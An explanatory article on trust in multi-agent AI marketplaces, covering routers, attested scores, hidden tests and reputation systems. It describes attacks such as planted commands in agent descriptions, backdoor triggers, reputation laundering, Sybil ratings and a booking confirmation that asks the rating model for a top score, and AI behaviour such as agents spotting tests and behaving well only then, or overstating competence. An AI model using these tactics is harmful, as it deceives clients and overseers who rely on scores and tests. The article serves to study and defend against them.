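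A router that always picks the agent with the highest claimed score sends it every task, so the system is only as good as that agent. Random choice gives the average quality of the pool. Following claims is therefore worse than random choice only if the agent with the highest claim is below average. If an agent with a true quality of 0.80 gets every task by claiming 0.99, the system still beats random choice as long as the pool's average is below 0.80.

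Choosing agents by their claimed competence did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of the 36 settings Prakash tried, mostly those where at least 30% of agents inflated their scores by a medium or large amount.

The 0.95 is an upper bound, because the simulation gave the router each agent's true quality as its attested score. A real test would measure quality with some error, and someone could cheat on it.

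Prakash also tried three real agents: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku restricted to answers of one or two sentences. The restricted copy had the highest claimed quality, so it got all ten reasoning tasks. Its answers averaged 8.90 out of 10, compared with 9.30 when agents were chosen at random, but with so few tasks the difference could easily be chance. Attested routing sent every task to Sonnet and also averaged 9.30, even though Sonnet was the judge and graded its own answers.

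### Overconfidence and false labels

An agent can overstate its competence without anyone intending to deceive. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model reviewed each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
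| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A router that believed these estimates would choose Gemini, which had the lowest success rate of the three. It would do worse than random choice, which would succeed 28% of the time, although no agent had lied. (With 100 tasks, the gap between 22% and 27% could be chance, and newer models have replaced all three.)

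The estimates also barely distinguished good solutions from bad ones. Given one of each, the models rated the good one higher about 51–58% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs first reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. An operator could also correct each model's average estimate, but only by measuring the model's true success rate, and the operator would then no longer need the estimate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated its success on 1,140 short Python tasks, though the more capable Claude models overestimated less.

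Some sellers seem to misrepresent what they offer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited three unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Replies from 11 of the 24 endpoints they tested did not match the typical replies of the model on sale, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the seller had substituted another model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% when bought from Google and about 37% when bought from the resellers.

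Economists call this a market for lemons, after George Akerlof's 1970 paper, which used bad second-hand cars as its example. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the argument to agents. A reliable agent and one that overstates its abilities can publish the same card at no cost, so a client can't use the card to tell them apart. An owner who spends money on reliability then earns no more than one who doesn't.

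### Who measured the score

An attacker would need a different method for each of Prakash's four labels:

| Label | Basis of the score | How an attacker could raise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-claimed | The agent's own report | Write a higher number |
| Runtime-observed | Results of recent live work | Arrange good results |
| Issuer-attested | A named third party's check, with a date | Bribe or mislead the third party |
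| Externally benchmarked | A standard set of tasks run by an outside service | Learn the tasks in advance |

A score also applies only to the skill tested. An agent may have a benchmark result for writing code but only its own claim of competence for creative writing. Prakash would give a self-claimed 0.95 less weight than a benchmarked 0.85 for the same skill, and would discount old scores because the model may have changed since.

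The labels help only if an agent can't write them itself. In Prakash's earlier paper, *LDP* (2026), a model combined the opinions of three small models on 15 tasks. Its answers averaged 7.85 out of 10 without information about their confidence and 7.65 with accurate information. When one of the three had a false confidence score of 0.99, marked as verified, the average fell to 6.85. The sample is small, but it illustrates how a false "verified" label can make answers worse than having no confidence information. Whoever measures a score should therefore sign it, and the router should check the signature. Prakash leaves the design of such signatures to future work.

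### ANTAP: routing on test results

Operators can also ignore agents' descriptions completely and test the agents themselves. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) introduces a router that does this, called ANTAP (Automatic Non-Textual Agent Picker).

The operator starts with *N* trusted questions whose answers it knows. The questions' embeddings form the rows of a matrix *Q*. Each of *K* agents answers every question. The result is +1 if the answer is correct and the agent made no unauthorised tool call, and −1 otherwise. These results fill a matrix *Y*, with one row per agent.

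ANTAP next looks for a matrix *W* that predicts the results from the embeddings. It minimises

$$\|WQ^\top-Y\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

where the double bars with a square mean the sum of all squared entries. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, so that a few unusual questions don't dominate, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. This method is called ridge regression. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

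$$W(Q^\top Q+\lambda I)=YQ$$

where *I* is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Since *Q*(*Q*<sup>⊤</sup>*Q* + λ*I*) = (*QQ*<sup>⊤</sup> + λ*I*)*Q*, the solution is

$$W^*=Y(QQ^\top+\lambda I)^{-1}Q$$

When a request arrives, ANTAP computes its embedding *z* and multiplies it by *W\**. This gives one score per agent, and the agent with the highest score gets the task. Everything to the right of *Y* in the solution depends only on the questions, so the operator computes it once. Adding an agent then takes *N* answers and one multiplication.

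Suppose there are only two test questions, one about hotels with the embedding (1, 0) and one about flights with the embedding (0, 1). With λ = 1, *QQ*<sup>⊤</sup> + λ*I* is twice the identity matrix, so *W\** is *Y* divided by two. A user asks for a hotel near the airport, and the request's embedding is (0.8, 0.6).

| Agent | Hotel question | Flight question | Row of *W\** | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
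| Hotel agent | +1 | −1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.1 |
| Flight agent | −1 | +1 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.1 |
| Boastful agent | −1 | −1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.7 |

The hotel agent gets the job. The boastful agent's card isn't an input to the calculation, so no claim or command in it can change that agent's score.

### ANTAP against two weak attackers

Alsheich and colleagues compared ANTAP with two other routers. AutoGen's router used Llama 3.2 3B, a small, older model, to choose an agent based on the agents' descriptions. EmbedLLM scored agents from embeddings, using the same test questions as ANTAP. The pool had four honest agents running on small models and one malicious agent.

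In the first attack, the malicious agent's description contained a planted command to choose it. In the second, the description was clean, but the agent ran on a version of Llama 2 7B with a backdoor that made it misbehave when a request contained a secret trigger phrase. The table shows how often each router chose the malicious agent on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. For the second attack, it gives the range across five backdoored versions, counting only requests with the trigger.

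| Router | Planted command | Backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ANTAP | 0.2% | 0.3–2.4% |
| EmbedLLM | 5.8% | 12–21% |
| AutoGen | 75.3% | 73–79% |

The 0.2% is weaker evidence than it looks. The malicious agent in that test was a mock that always failed, so Alsheich and colleagues set all its results to −1. ANTAP's formula therefore always gives it the exact negative of a perfect agent's score, so it could rarely win. EmbedLLM also achieved most of the drop from 75.3%, which suggests that ignoring descriptions matters more than ANTAP's particular formula. In another set of tests, the malicious agent ran on Qwen 2.5 7B instead of always failing. AutoGen chose it 25% of the time in the default setup, and ANTAP chose it 1.3%.

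The backdoor test also favoured ANTAP. Half the test questions contained the trigger, so the operator observed the misbehaviour before routing anything. A real attacker would keep the trigger secret. When Alsheich and colleagues removed those questions, ANTAP still chose the malicious agent at most 4.6% of the time. But that agent answered only about 33% of ordinary questions correctly, compared with 71% for the best honest agent, so its low accuracy was already a good reason to route questions elsewhere.

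Neither test included a competent agent with an unknown trigger. If the boastful agent in the example had answered both questions correctly, its row would be (0.5, 0.5), its score would be 0.7, and it would win the booking.

Alsheich and colleagues also sent harmful requests from the AgentHarm benchmark to a pool with no malicious agent, where the router was supposed to pick an agent that would refuse. The paper reports these results inconsistently. In its main results table, 54.55% of requests reached an agent that complied under ANTAP and 67.61% did under AutoGen, while the text gives 64.77% and 94.32%. ANTAP does better in both versions, but more than half of its requests still reached an agent that complied. ANTAP had only 32 example requests to learn from for this test.

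An adaptive attacker with full access to the router then added up to 16 words to the harmful requests to steer them to an agent that would comply. Adding three words raised EmbedLLM's rate from 64% to over 86%, while ANTAP's stayed between 55% and 63%. The attacker chose from about 3,000 common words, so a wider search might do better. The attacker changed only the requests, and Alsheich and colleagues didn't test an agent that had prepared for the questions used to measure it.

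### Agents that behave well only when tested

MMLU's questions and answers are public, so an owner could prepare an agent for them in advance. Alsheich and colleagues assume that the test questions are trustworthy and leave their protection to other work. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a related danger, in which somebody corrupts a benchmark's answer key so that malicious behaviour counts as correct. If many agents use the same benchmark to decide whom to trust, the error affects all of them.

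Secret test questions don't solve the problem if they still look like a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 judged whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of standard test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. An owner who can recognise tests this well could give them better service than customers get.

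A model may also behave differently under test without its owner planning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to remark that it was being tested. In some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave when given an opportunity.

Tests are also better at showing that an agent has a skill than at showing that it has no hidden behaviour. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one successful example proves that a capability exists, but no practical number of tests can prove that it doesn't if the agent has a reason to hide it. A hotel agent that books 50 test rooms correctly could still copy a particular guest's passport details.

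### Hidden test tasks

A client can make tests harder to recognise by mixing them into ordinary work. Companies that hire people online to label data already do this with "golden questions", whose answers they know. A travel service could occasionally send a hotel request for which it has already checked the prices and availability.

Suppose an agent does a share ρ of its jobs badly, but always behaves well on test tasks it recognises, which are a share *r* of all *m* tests. If every bad result on a test is visible, the chance of catching the agent at least once is

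$$1-\big(1-\rho(1-r)\big)^m$$

A client that runs 20 tests on an agent that cheats on 10% of jobs has an 88% chance of catching it if the agent recognises none of the tests, but only a 2% chance if it recognises 99% of them. If the agent cheats on 1% of jobs, 20 unrecognised tests catch it 18% of the time. An honest agent that makes mistakes on 5% of jobs would fail at least one of the 20 tests 64% of the time, so the client can't reject an agent after one failure. It has to count failures and compare them with the error rate it expects.

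Williams and colleagues made tests more realistic by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, cutting each one off after a user's message, and having the model under test write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled these as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, so at most about 14% of the time. With *r* = 14%, the 20 tests would have an 83% chance of catching the agent that cheats on 10% of jobs. That chance would be lower if the agent could spot tests better than GPT-5.2 did.

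Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because a hotel agent needs a booking system that responds. For programming work, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses, using a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. When a GPT-5.4-based judge was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time. That fell to 11.6% when the simulating model didn't have the code and records. A travel service could build similar tests from old bookings, but it would first have to remove customers' details, because it would be sending the requests to agents it doesn't yet trust.

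Experience with human workers suggests how many tests to give agents and how those tests become less effective. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of control questions should be the square root of the number of answers a worker gives. By that rule, an agent with 400 jobs would get 20 tests, and one with 10,000 jobs would get 100. The paper also warns that workers notice and flag repeated questions from a small pool. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds that workers can collude against golden questions. One owner with several agent accounts could do this easily by comparing the requests each account receives, so a client should use each test once and avoid sending it to several new agents.

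### Changes after the test

A test result, like a registry's approval, covers only the version examined. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the resellers that passed their checks. Mittal proposes giving every score an expiry date and cancelling the score whenever the underlying model changes. A card might show that an agent scored 0.91 on a named benchmark with version 3.2 of its model, and that the score is valid for 30 days. But cancellation depends on the agent's owner reporting the model change, which a dishonest owner won't do, so clients also need agents to be retested at unpredictable times.

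An owner could also use a cheaper model for only some jobs. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes an audit to detect this. The audit measures how improbable each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusting for settings that affect all replies, such as randomness. It then counts the replies that are still unusually improbable. One audit takes 200 requests and costs less than $0.16 in API charges. Across 16 combinations of models and settings, the median chance of detection was 55% when a cheaper model wrote 5% of replies, 99% when it wrote 10%, and 100% when it wrote 25%. No honest provider had a false alarm rate above 7%.

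The results varied with the substitute, though. In one setting, the audit detected an older version of the advertised model only 7% of the time, even when that version wrote a quarter of the replies. The auditor also needs a copy of the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models. Because the audit is designed to tolerate changes to a provider's standing instructions, it isn't suited to finding an agent whose owner has rewritten them.

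*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) suggests trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that can prove what software they are running. These could show that the model serving customers is the one that was tested, but providers would have to adopt them.

### Who pays for the tests

Thorough tests of agents are expensive. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent through eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in API fees. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass of one programming benchmark costs several hundred dollars, and that a pass of another costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model. A registry that tested 400 agents at $800 each would spend $320,000 per round, or about $17 million a year if it retested them weekly.

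Short questions like ANTAP's cost much less. When Alsheich and colleagues used 100 test questions instead of 1,000, routing accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, but ANTAP still avoided the backdoored agent. An operator could use a small test for most agents and save more expensive tests for agents that handle payments or personal data.

If the agents' owners pay, the price affects who takes the test. In Mittal's model, *g* is what an agent gains when clients consider it reliable, *c<sub>H</sub>* is the cost of passing the test for an agent that really is reliable, and *c* is the additional cost of passing for one that isn't. The test separates the two kinds of agent only if

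$$c_H\le g \quad\text{and}\quad c_H+c>g$$

Suppose a good score brings in $1,000 of extra business and the test costs $800. A reliable agent gains $200 by taking it. An unreliable agent stays away only if faking a pass costs more than $200 on top of the test fee, and faking may cost almost nothing if the answer key is public. A small newcomer that expects only $500 of extra business won't take the test, even if it is reliable. A registry could pay for newcomers' first tests, but someone could then register many agents to use up the budget.

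If every client tests for itself, an agent may take the same test hundreds of times. Mittal suggests an independent attester could run the test once and issue a signed result that all clients can use. The attester might take bribes, so it should publish enough detail for others to repeat the test, and it could put up a deposit to compensate clients if its scores prove false. To keep the questions hidden while they are in use, the attester could publish each set only after retiring it, though it would then have to keep producing new ones.

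Mittal acknowledges that an owner and an attester who collude can still profit for a while, and that repeating a test won't reveal a biased choice of questions. Clients can also check an attester's scores against the results they get themselves. If hotel agents with an attested score of 0.9 keep getting one booking in three wrong, the client should stop relying on that attester.

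## Reputation scores built from past work and ratings

A client that checks an agent's work after every job collects evidence about the agent without running a separate test. A reputation score summarises this evidence for whoever chooses an agent next. The score can be based on results that a program has checked, or on ratings from people and other agents. An attacker can distort a score based on checked results by doing well on work unlike the jobs the score is later used to assign, and a score based on ratings by submitting fake ones.

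### One score per agent or one per skill

A global score averages everything an agent has done, which misleads clients if agents specialise. Xia and Wang examined published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps and a program checks the outcome. The agents combined different planning methods with older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA3-70B. The best agent for phone tasks used GPT-4 Turbo, while the best agents for payments and music both used GPT-4o but with different planning methods.

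Sending every task to the agent with the best overall record would have completed 48.8% of tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app would have completed 54.2%. The gain is probably a little smaller in practice, because the agents were chosen and scored on the same results.

If each skill is scored separately, an agent with 100 past jobs across 20 skills averages only five jobs per score. A designer can let results in one skill count towards a related one, since an agent that books flights well is probably decent at booking trains. Xia and Wang simulated 12 agents with one result each in four skills. Separate scores gave a routing regret of 0.176, and counting results from related skills cut it to 0.107. The advantage disappeared as the agents' records grew.

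### How borrowed evidence enters a score

Xia and Wang estimate agent *i*'s competence at skill *k* as a weighted average of its results in all skills:

$$\hat\tau_{ik}=\frac{\sum_{s}w_{ks}\,n_{is}\,o_{is}}{\sum_{s}w_{ks}\,n_{is}}$$

The sums run over every skill *s*. *n<sub>is</sub>* is the number of results the agent has in skill *s*, and *o<sub>is</sub>* is their average score from 0 to 1. The weight *w<sub>ks</sub>* sets how much a result in *s* counts towards skill *k*. It is 1 if *s* and *k* are the same skill, β if they are related and 0 if they are unrelated. Setting β to 0 gives a separate score for each skill, and setting every weight to 1 gives a global score.

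Suppose an agent has two hotel bookings with an average of 0.5 and 20 flight bookings with an average of 0.9. With β = 0.1, the 20 flights count as much as two hotels, and the estimate for hotels is

$$\frac{2\times 0.5+0.1\times 20\times 0.9}{2+0.1\times 20}=0.70$$

Now take an attacker with no hotel bookings and *B* flight bookings with an average score of *o<sub>f</sub>*. The hotel terms are zero, so

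$$\hat\tau_{\text{hotel}}=\frac{0+\beta B\,o_f}{0+\beta B}=o_f$$

With no hotel bookings, both β and *B* cancel. One successful flight booking gives an estimate of (0.1 × 1 × 1)/(0.1 × 1) = 1, so the router rates the attacker as a perfect hotel agent, ahead of an honest one with 200 hotel bookings and an average of 0.95. A thousand more successful flight bookings would not change the estimate. The small weight β was meant to make flight bookings count for less, but it can do that only when the agent also has hotel bookings.

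Xia and Wang call this laundering, because a reputation earned in a low-value skill then counts as a reputation in a valuable one. The attacker's one flight booking can be real, and a trusted third party can attest to it, so attested scores don't prevent the attack.

### Laundering on AppWorld

To test this on real records, Xia and Wang added an invented agent to the AppWorld results. It had a perfect record in the note-taking app and no record in the phone app. Honest agents that did well in one app also tended to do well in the other (a correlation of 0.86), so using an agent's record in one app to judge it in the other looked justified.

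With β = 0.1, the router sent the phone tasks to the attacker, which couldn't do any of them, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. The 0.94 must be the loss on phone tasks alone, since averaging over other skills would have lowered it. Xia and Wang list 0.05 as the smallest β at which the attack worked, but by their own algebra any value above zero should be enough.

The false record also distorted a check operators could use to decide whether per-skill scores are worth having. The check compares the best agent for each skill with the best agent overall. It showed a gain of 0.19 on the honest records but a loss of 0.06 once the attacker's results were included, which would have led an operator who trusted it to abandon a method that worked.

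Most of the defences they tried had no effect on the regret:

- A limit on how many easy results an agent can accumulate fails because one is enough.
- Lowering β, or capping the borrowed contribution, leaves the estimate where it was.
- Setting β according to the measured correlation between skills fails when the skills really are correlated, as they were here.
- A detector for agents with a perfect easy record and no direct record found every attacker without false alarms, but the router still has to act on the warning.

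The only defence that worked was a zero-evidence gate, which stops an agent with no results in a skill from borrowing results for it. This brought the regret back to 0.

An attacker can get past the gate by attempting one phone task and failing. It then has a direct record, so borrowing resumes, but its failures now count against it. With *f* failures and *B* perfect results in the easy skill, the estimate is βB/(βB + f):

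| Failed phone tasks | Easy successes | Estimate | Phone tasks captured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, without the gate | 1 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1 | 64 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 2 | 64 | 0.76 | No |
| 8 | 64 | 0.44 | No |

The cost of bypassing the gate, which Xia and Wang describe as steep, depends on the price of the easy task. Sixty-four note-taking jobs might cost very little, and the attacker has no reason to fail more than once. A single success would be even better for the attacker. If an accomplice orders one simple phone task and the attacker completes it, the formula again gives an estimate of 1.

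An operator could require ten direct results instead of one before an agent competes for valuable jobs. Honest newcomers would then need small trial jobs to build a record. The operator could also start every agent with a few imaginary average results, which Xia and Wang didn't test. If each agent starts with five results of 0.5 in every skill, one flight booking gives a hotel estimate of (0.1 + 2.5)/(0.1 + 5) = 0.51, and reaching 0.9 takes 200 flight bookings. The estimate then depends again on the amount of easy evidence, so limiting that evidence would help.

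### Ratings that depend on other ratings

A program can check whether a payment went through, but not whether a translation reads well or a hotel was pleasant. To judge those, a system has to rely on ratings and decide whose ratings to believe.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives more weight to ratings from members who are themselves well rated. Agent *j*'s score is

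$$t_j=(1-a)\sum_i t_i\,c_{ij}+a\,p_j$$

where *c<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of agent *i*'s trust that it places in *j*, and *p<sub>j</sub>* is a starting share that doesn't depend on ratings. The constant *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the starting shares matter. A program guesses the scores and reapplies the formula until they stop changing. The result is the share of time that a walker would spend at each agent if it kept following ratings from one agent to the next and occasionally, with probability *a*, jumped to an agent drawn from the starting shares. Google's PageRank scores web pages in a similar way, with links in place of ratings.

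Suppose ten honest agents rate one another, nobody rates the attacker, and all 11 have equal starting shares. With *a* = 0.2, the attacker's score is 0.2/11, or about 0.02, while the honest agents average 0.10. The attacker then registers nine Sybil identities that rate only the attacker, and it rates only them. Half of all jumps now land on the attacker's ten identities, and the walker can leave them only by jumping again. The attacker's own score rises to 0.23, and the honest average falls to 0.05.

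EigenTrust defends against Sybil identities by giving starting shares only to a few pre-trusted members. The Sybil identities then have no score to pass on unless an honest agent rates one of them. But somebody has to choose the trusted members, and a loop of false ratings can still amplify the effect of one careless rating. In the example, the loop would multiply the trust that the attacker received by up to 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8.

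Easily created identities also permit whitewashing, in which an agent with a bad record registers again under a new name. The agent benefits whenever a bad record is worse than none. Systems can start newcomers with a low score, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes letting a new identity's influence grow over several reporting periods, or faster if it puts up a deposit or proves what software it runs.

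Krishanamachari and Rajesh's design ranks agents from callers' reports of how many calls they made and how many succeeded. The receiving agent can confirm the number of calls, and the registry audits 1–5% of the records at random. Confirmation helps when one side is honest, but not against "usage pumping", in which colluding agents call each other to look busy, because both sides will confirm the same false total.

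### What Cheng and Friedman proved

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that part of this problem has no solution. They treat a reputation system as a function that gives every member a score based on a fixed network of ratings. The function is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the members are. EigenTrust is symmetric with equal starting shares but not with pre-trusted members. A function is *sybilproof* if no member can ever do better by adding false identities and ratings among them. They proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof, apart from trivial ones that never distinguish between members.

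An attacker who registers enough identities can copy the whole network, with a counterpart for every member and every rating. A symmetric reputation function gives each counterpart the same score as the original member, so the attacker's counterpart of the best-rated member ties for first place.

Under the theorem, a beneficial attack always exists, but it may be expensive or bring only a small gain. A registration fee, for example, could make copying the network unprofitable. The theorem does not cover functions that favour particular members. Cheng and Friedman also gave conditions under which scores that measure trust along paths from one chosen member are sybilproof. With such scores, two clients can see different values for the same agent, because each starts from the agents it already trusts. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*,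 argue that more damaging Sybil attacks call for stricter requirements than these.

### Ratings on three blockchains

ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for posting feedback about agents, has produced a large public record of ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the standard's launch in early 2026 to 13 May, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings. Few agents seemed ready for work, since only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service.

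The standard prevents owners from rating their own agents, but they can open another wallet and rate from there. It also allows ratings of almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have pulled that average to zero.

Limiting ratings to the range 0–100 would stop such extreme values, but not ordinary inflation. Raising an average from *m* to a target τ takes

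$$k=\left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{100-\tau}\right\rceil$$

ratings of 100, where *n* is the number of existing ratings and the brackets mean rounding up. An agent with four ratings and an average of 80 needs four more to reach 90. The median agent on each chain needed only one. Posting it cost about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two chains.

To find Sybil reviewers, Xiong and colleagues looked up which account had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. They then followed the chain of funders back to its root and grouped reviewers with the same root. They ignored smart contracts as funders because these can be shared infrastructure.

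A common funder doesn't prove common control, since strangers who withdraw money from the same exchange could also appear to share a funder. But the reviewers' behaviour makes coincidence unlikely in the largest groups. One account on BNB Smart Chain had funded 20 reviewers that posted 21,863 ratings of just 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator's 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

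| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with flagged ratings | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median change in score without flagged ratings | −11.0 | +9.1 | +0.2 |

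(The last row covers only agents that also had other ratings.)

Removing the flagged ratings leaves most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no reputation. Those ratings didn't generally raise scores, which fits automated mass posting better than a campaign to promote particular agents.

Ethereum has less false feedback, but more of it seems to have a purpose. Of the 253 rated agents with a valid description and a listed service, 205 (81%) had flagged ratings, and 61 of these had no other ratings. Among the other 144, removing the flagged ratings lowered the score by a median of 15.9 points. Clients are most likely to choose agents with a valid description and a listed service, so Xiong and colleagues suspect that attackers targeted them. They didn't measure whether the inflated scores brought in more work.

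One recommended defense is to replace the average rating with the median, which an attacker can't control without supplying about half of the ratings. This would help more on Ethereum than on the other two chains, where flagged reviewers already supply over 90% of ratings. Another recommendation is to cap each funder's influence, although an attacker could respond by using several funders.

Another recommendation is to accept ratings only from paying customers. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment, but the contract doesn't check it. On Base, 92.6% of ratings with this field filled in came from flagged reviewers, the same rate as among ratings without any evidence. Even a real payment is weak evidence if the attacker is paying its own agent, because the attacker gets the money back.

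### Anduin: reputation from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) builds a reputation system around this weakness. An attacker loses only fees when it moves money between its own accounts, but loses the whole payment when it pays someone else. The system therefore counts an agent's earnings only to the extent that a chain of payments connects them to providers the client already uses.

Suppose a travel assistant has paid a flight agent $4, and another buyer has paid the same flight agent $8 and a hotel agent $8. This buyer is a co-user because it shares a provider with the assistant, and its payments complete a path from the assistant through the flight agent to the hotel agent. Ramji and colleagues treat each payment as a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. The hotel agent's rating is the maximum flow, which is the most that could run from the assistant to the hotel agent through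 all such paths combined. Here the rating is $4, because the assistant's payment is the narrowest pipe.

If a second co-user has paid each agent $1, the maximum flow stays at $4, because both paths share the assistant's pipe. This leaves many candidates with tied ratings, so Ramji and colleagues add two variants. The summed version measures the flow through each co-user separately and adds the results, which gives $4 + $1 = $5. The amplified version multiplies the assistant's pipe by the number of co-users who also paid the candidate, here two, which gives $8.

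An attacker can invent any number of buyers and have them pay its own hotel agent, losing only the fees. But to count as co-users, these buyers must also pay the flight agent, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. All the flow to the attacker's agent has to pass through these flight payments, so if they total *m* dollars, the agent's rating can't exceed *m* under any of the three versions, however many false buyers the attacker uses. Cheng and Friedman's theorem doesn't exclude this limit, because every score starts from one client's own payments and the rule is therefore not symmetric.

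Ramji and colleagues tested the ratings on x402, a system that lets software pay for web services with digital dollars. Their records cover 66.1 million payments over 157 days in 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. They computed ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June, then looked at 813 buyers who later paid an established provider for the first time. For each buyer, they checked whether that provider had ranked first among the candidates, which averaged 381.

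They also simulated an attacker that adds a new provider and as many false buyers as it likes, and calculated the least it would have to spend to reach a given rank for all 813 buyers:

| Rating based on | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of buyers | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Co-users' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of co-users | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
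| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow predicted purchases about as well as counting co-users, and it raised the cost of reaching first place 23-fold to $8,259, which is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent. Counting all buyers makes first place even more expensive, but only because a few very popular providers hold the top places. A place in the top 25 costs $310 under that method.

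These amounts are small for each victim. Capturing the buyer that had spent the most, $12,612, would cost $291, so the attack pays if it wins a single order that earns more than that. Extending it from the 79 biggest buyers to all 813 adds less than $4 per buyer. If a language model makes the final choice from a shortlist of 25, the attacker only has to pay to reach the shortlist, which costs an average of 68 cents per buyer under amplified flow, and could then use a persuasive description to get the model to choose it.

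The guarantee also assumes that the attacker runs none of the providers the client already uses. An attacker could break this assumption by first selling the client a cheap but real service. Suppose the assistant has paid $5 to the attacker's currency converter. False buyers can pay the converter too, and the attacker now gets that money back. Plain maximum flow still credits the attacker's hotel agent with at most $5 through the converter. Summed flow credits it with up to $5 for every false buyer, and each false buyer costs the attacker about 3.4 cents in fees. As with laundering across skills, honest work on a cheap job makes it easier for the attacker to capture a valuable one.

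A high score in the first column shows that a rating predicts what buyers pay for next, but not that the service is good. The ratings can't help a client that has never bought anything, and a new provider has no rating until a co-user pays it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new clients start from a list of vetted providers.

### Votes that carry little information

Reputation can also fail without an attacker, if raters don't judge what they rate. Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first weeks, 27 January to 9 March 2026.

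The agents rarely voted on comments. 97.3% of comments had no upvotes, and comments received 1,084 downvotes across the whole collection. A single upvote would therefore have put a comment ahead of 97% of the others. Posts got more votes, but upvotes barely correlated with a post's length (0.06) or whether it included a link (0.02). Length and links are crude measures of quality, so this doesn't show that the votes were random. Upvotes correlated more strongly with the number of comments (0.32), probably because posts with early votes appear higher in the feed and then attract more votes and comments.

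Karma, the site's reputation score, was almost unrelated to how active an agent was (correlation 0.05). The agent with the most karma, about 235,000 points, had written four posts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the lack of votes to the agents' instructions. Every half hour, each agent fetched a checklist from the site and carried it out. Commenting was a step on the list, but upvoting good posts was only general advice, which the agents mostly ignored. A marketplace that wants more ratings from agents should therefore make rating an explicit step after each job, although this would not necessarily make the ratings more careful.

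A reader also can't assume that each vote comes from a separate agent. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that people can use a script to post through agents' accounts, and reports a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute.

### Reviews that instruct the model reading them

When a language model writes the rating, the agent under review can address the model directly. A hotel agent could add a line to its booking confirmation that asks for a top score, and the orchestrator's model would read the line just before rating the job. The effect of this prompt injection outlasts the conversation because the false rating stays in the record.

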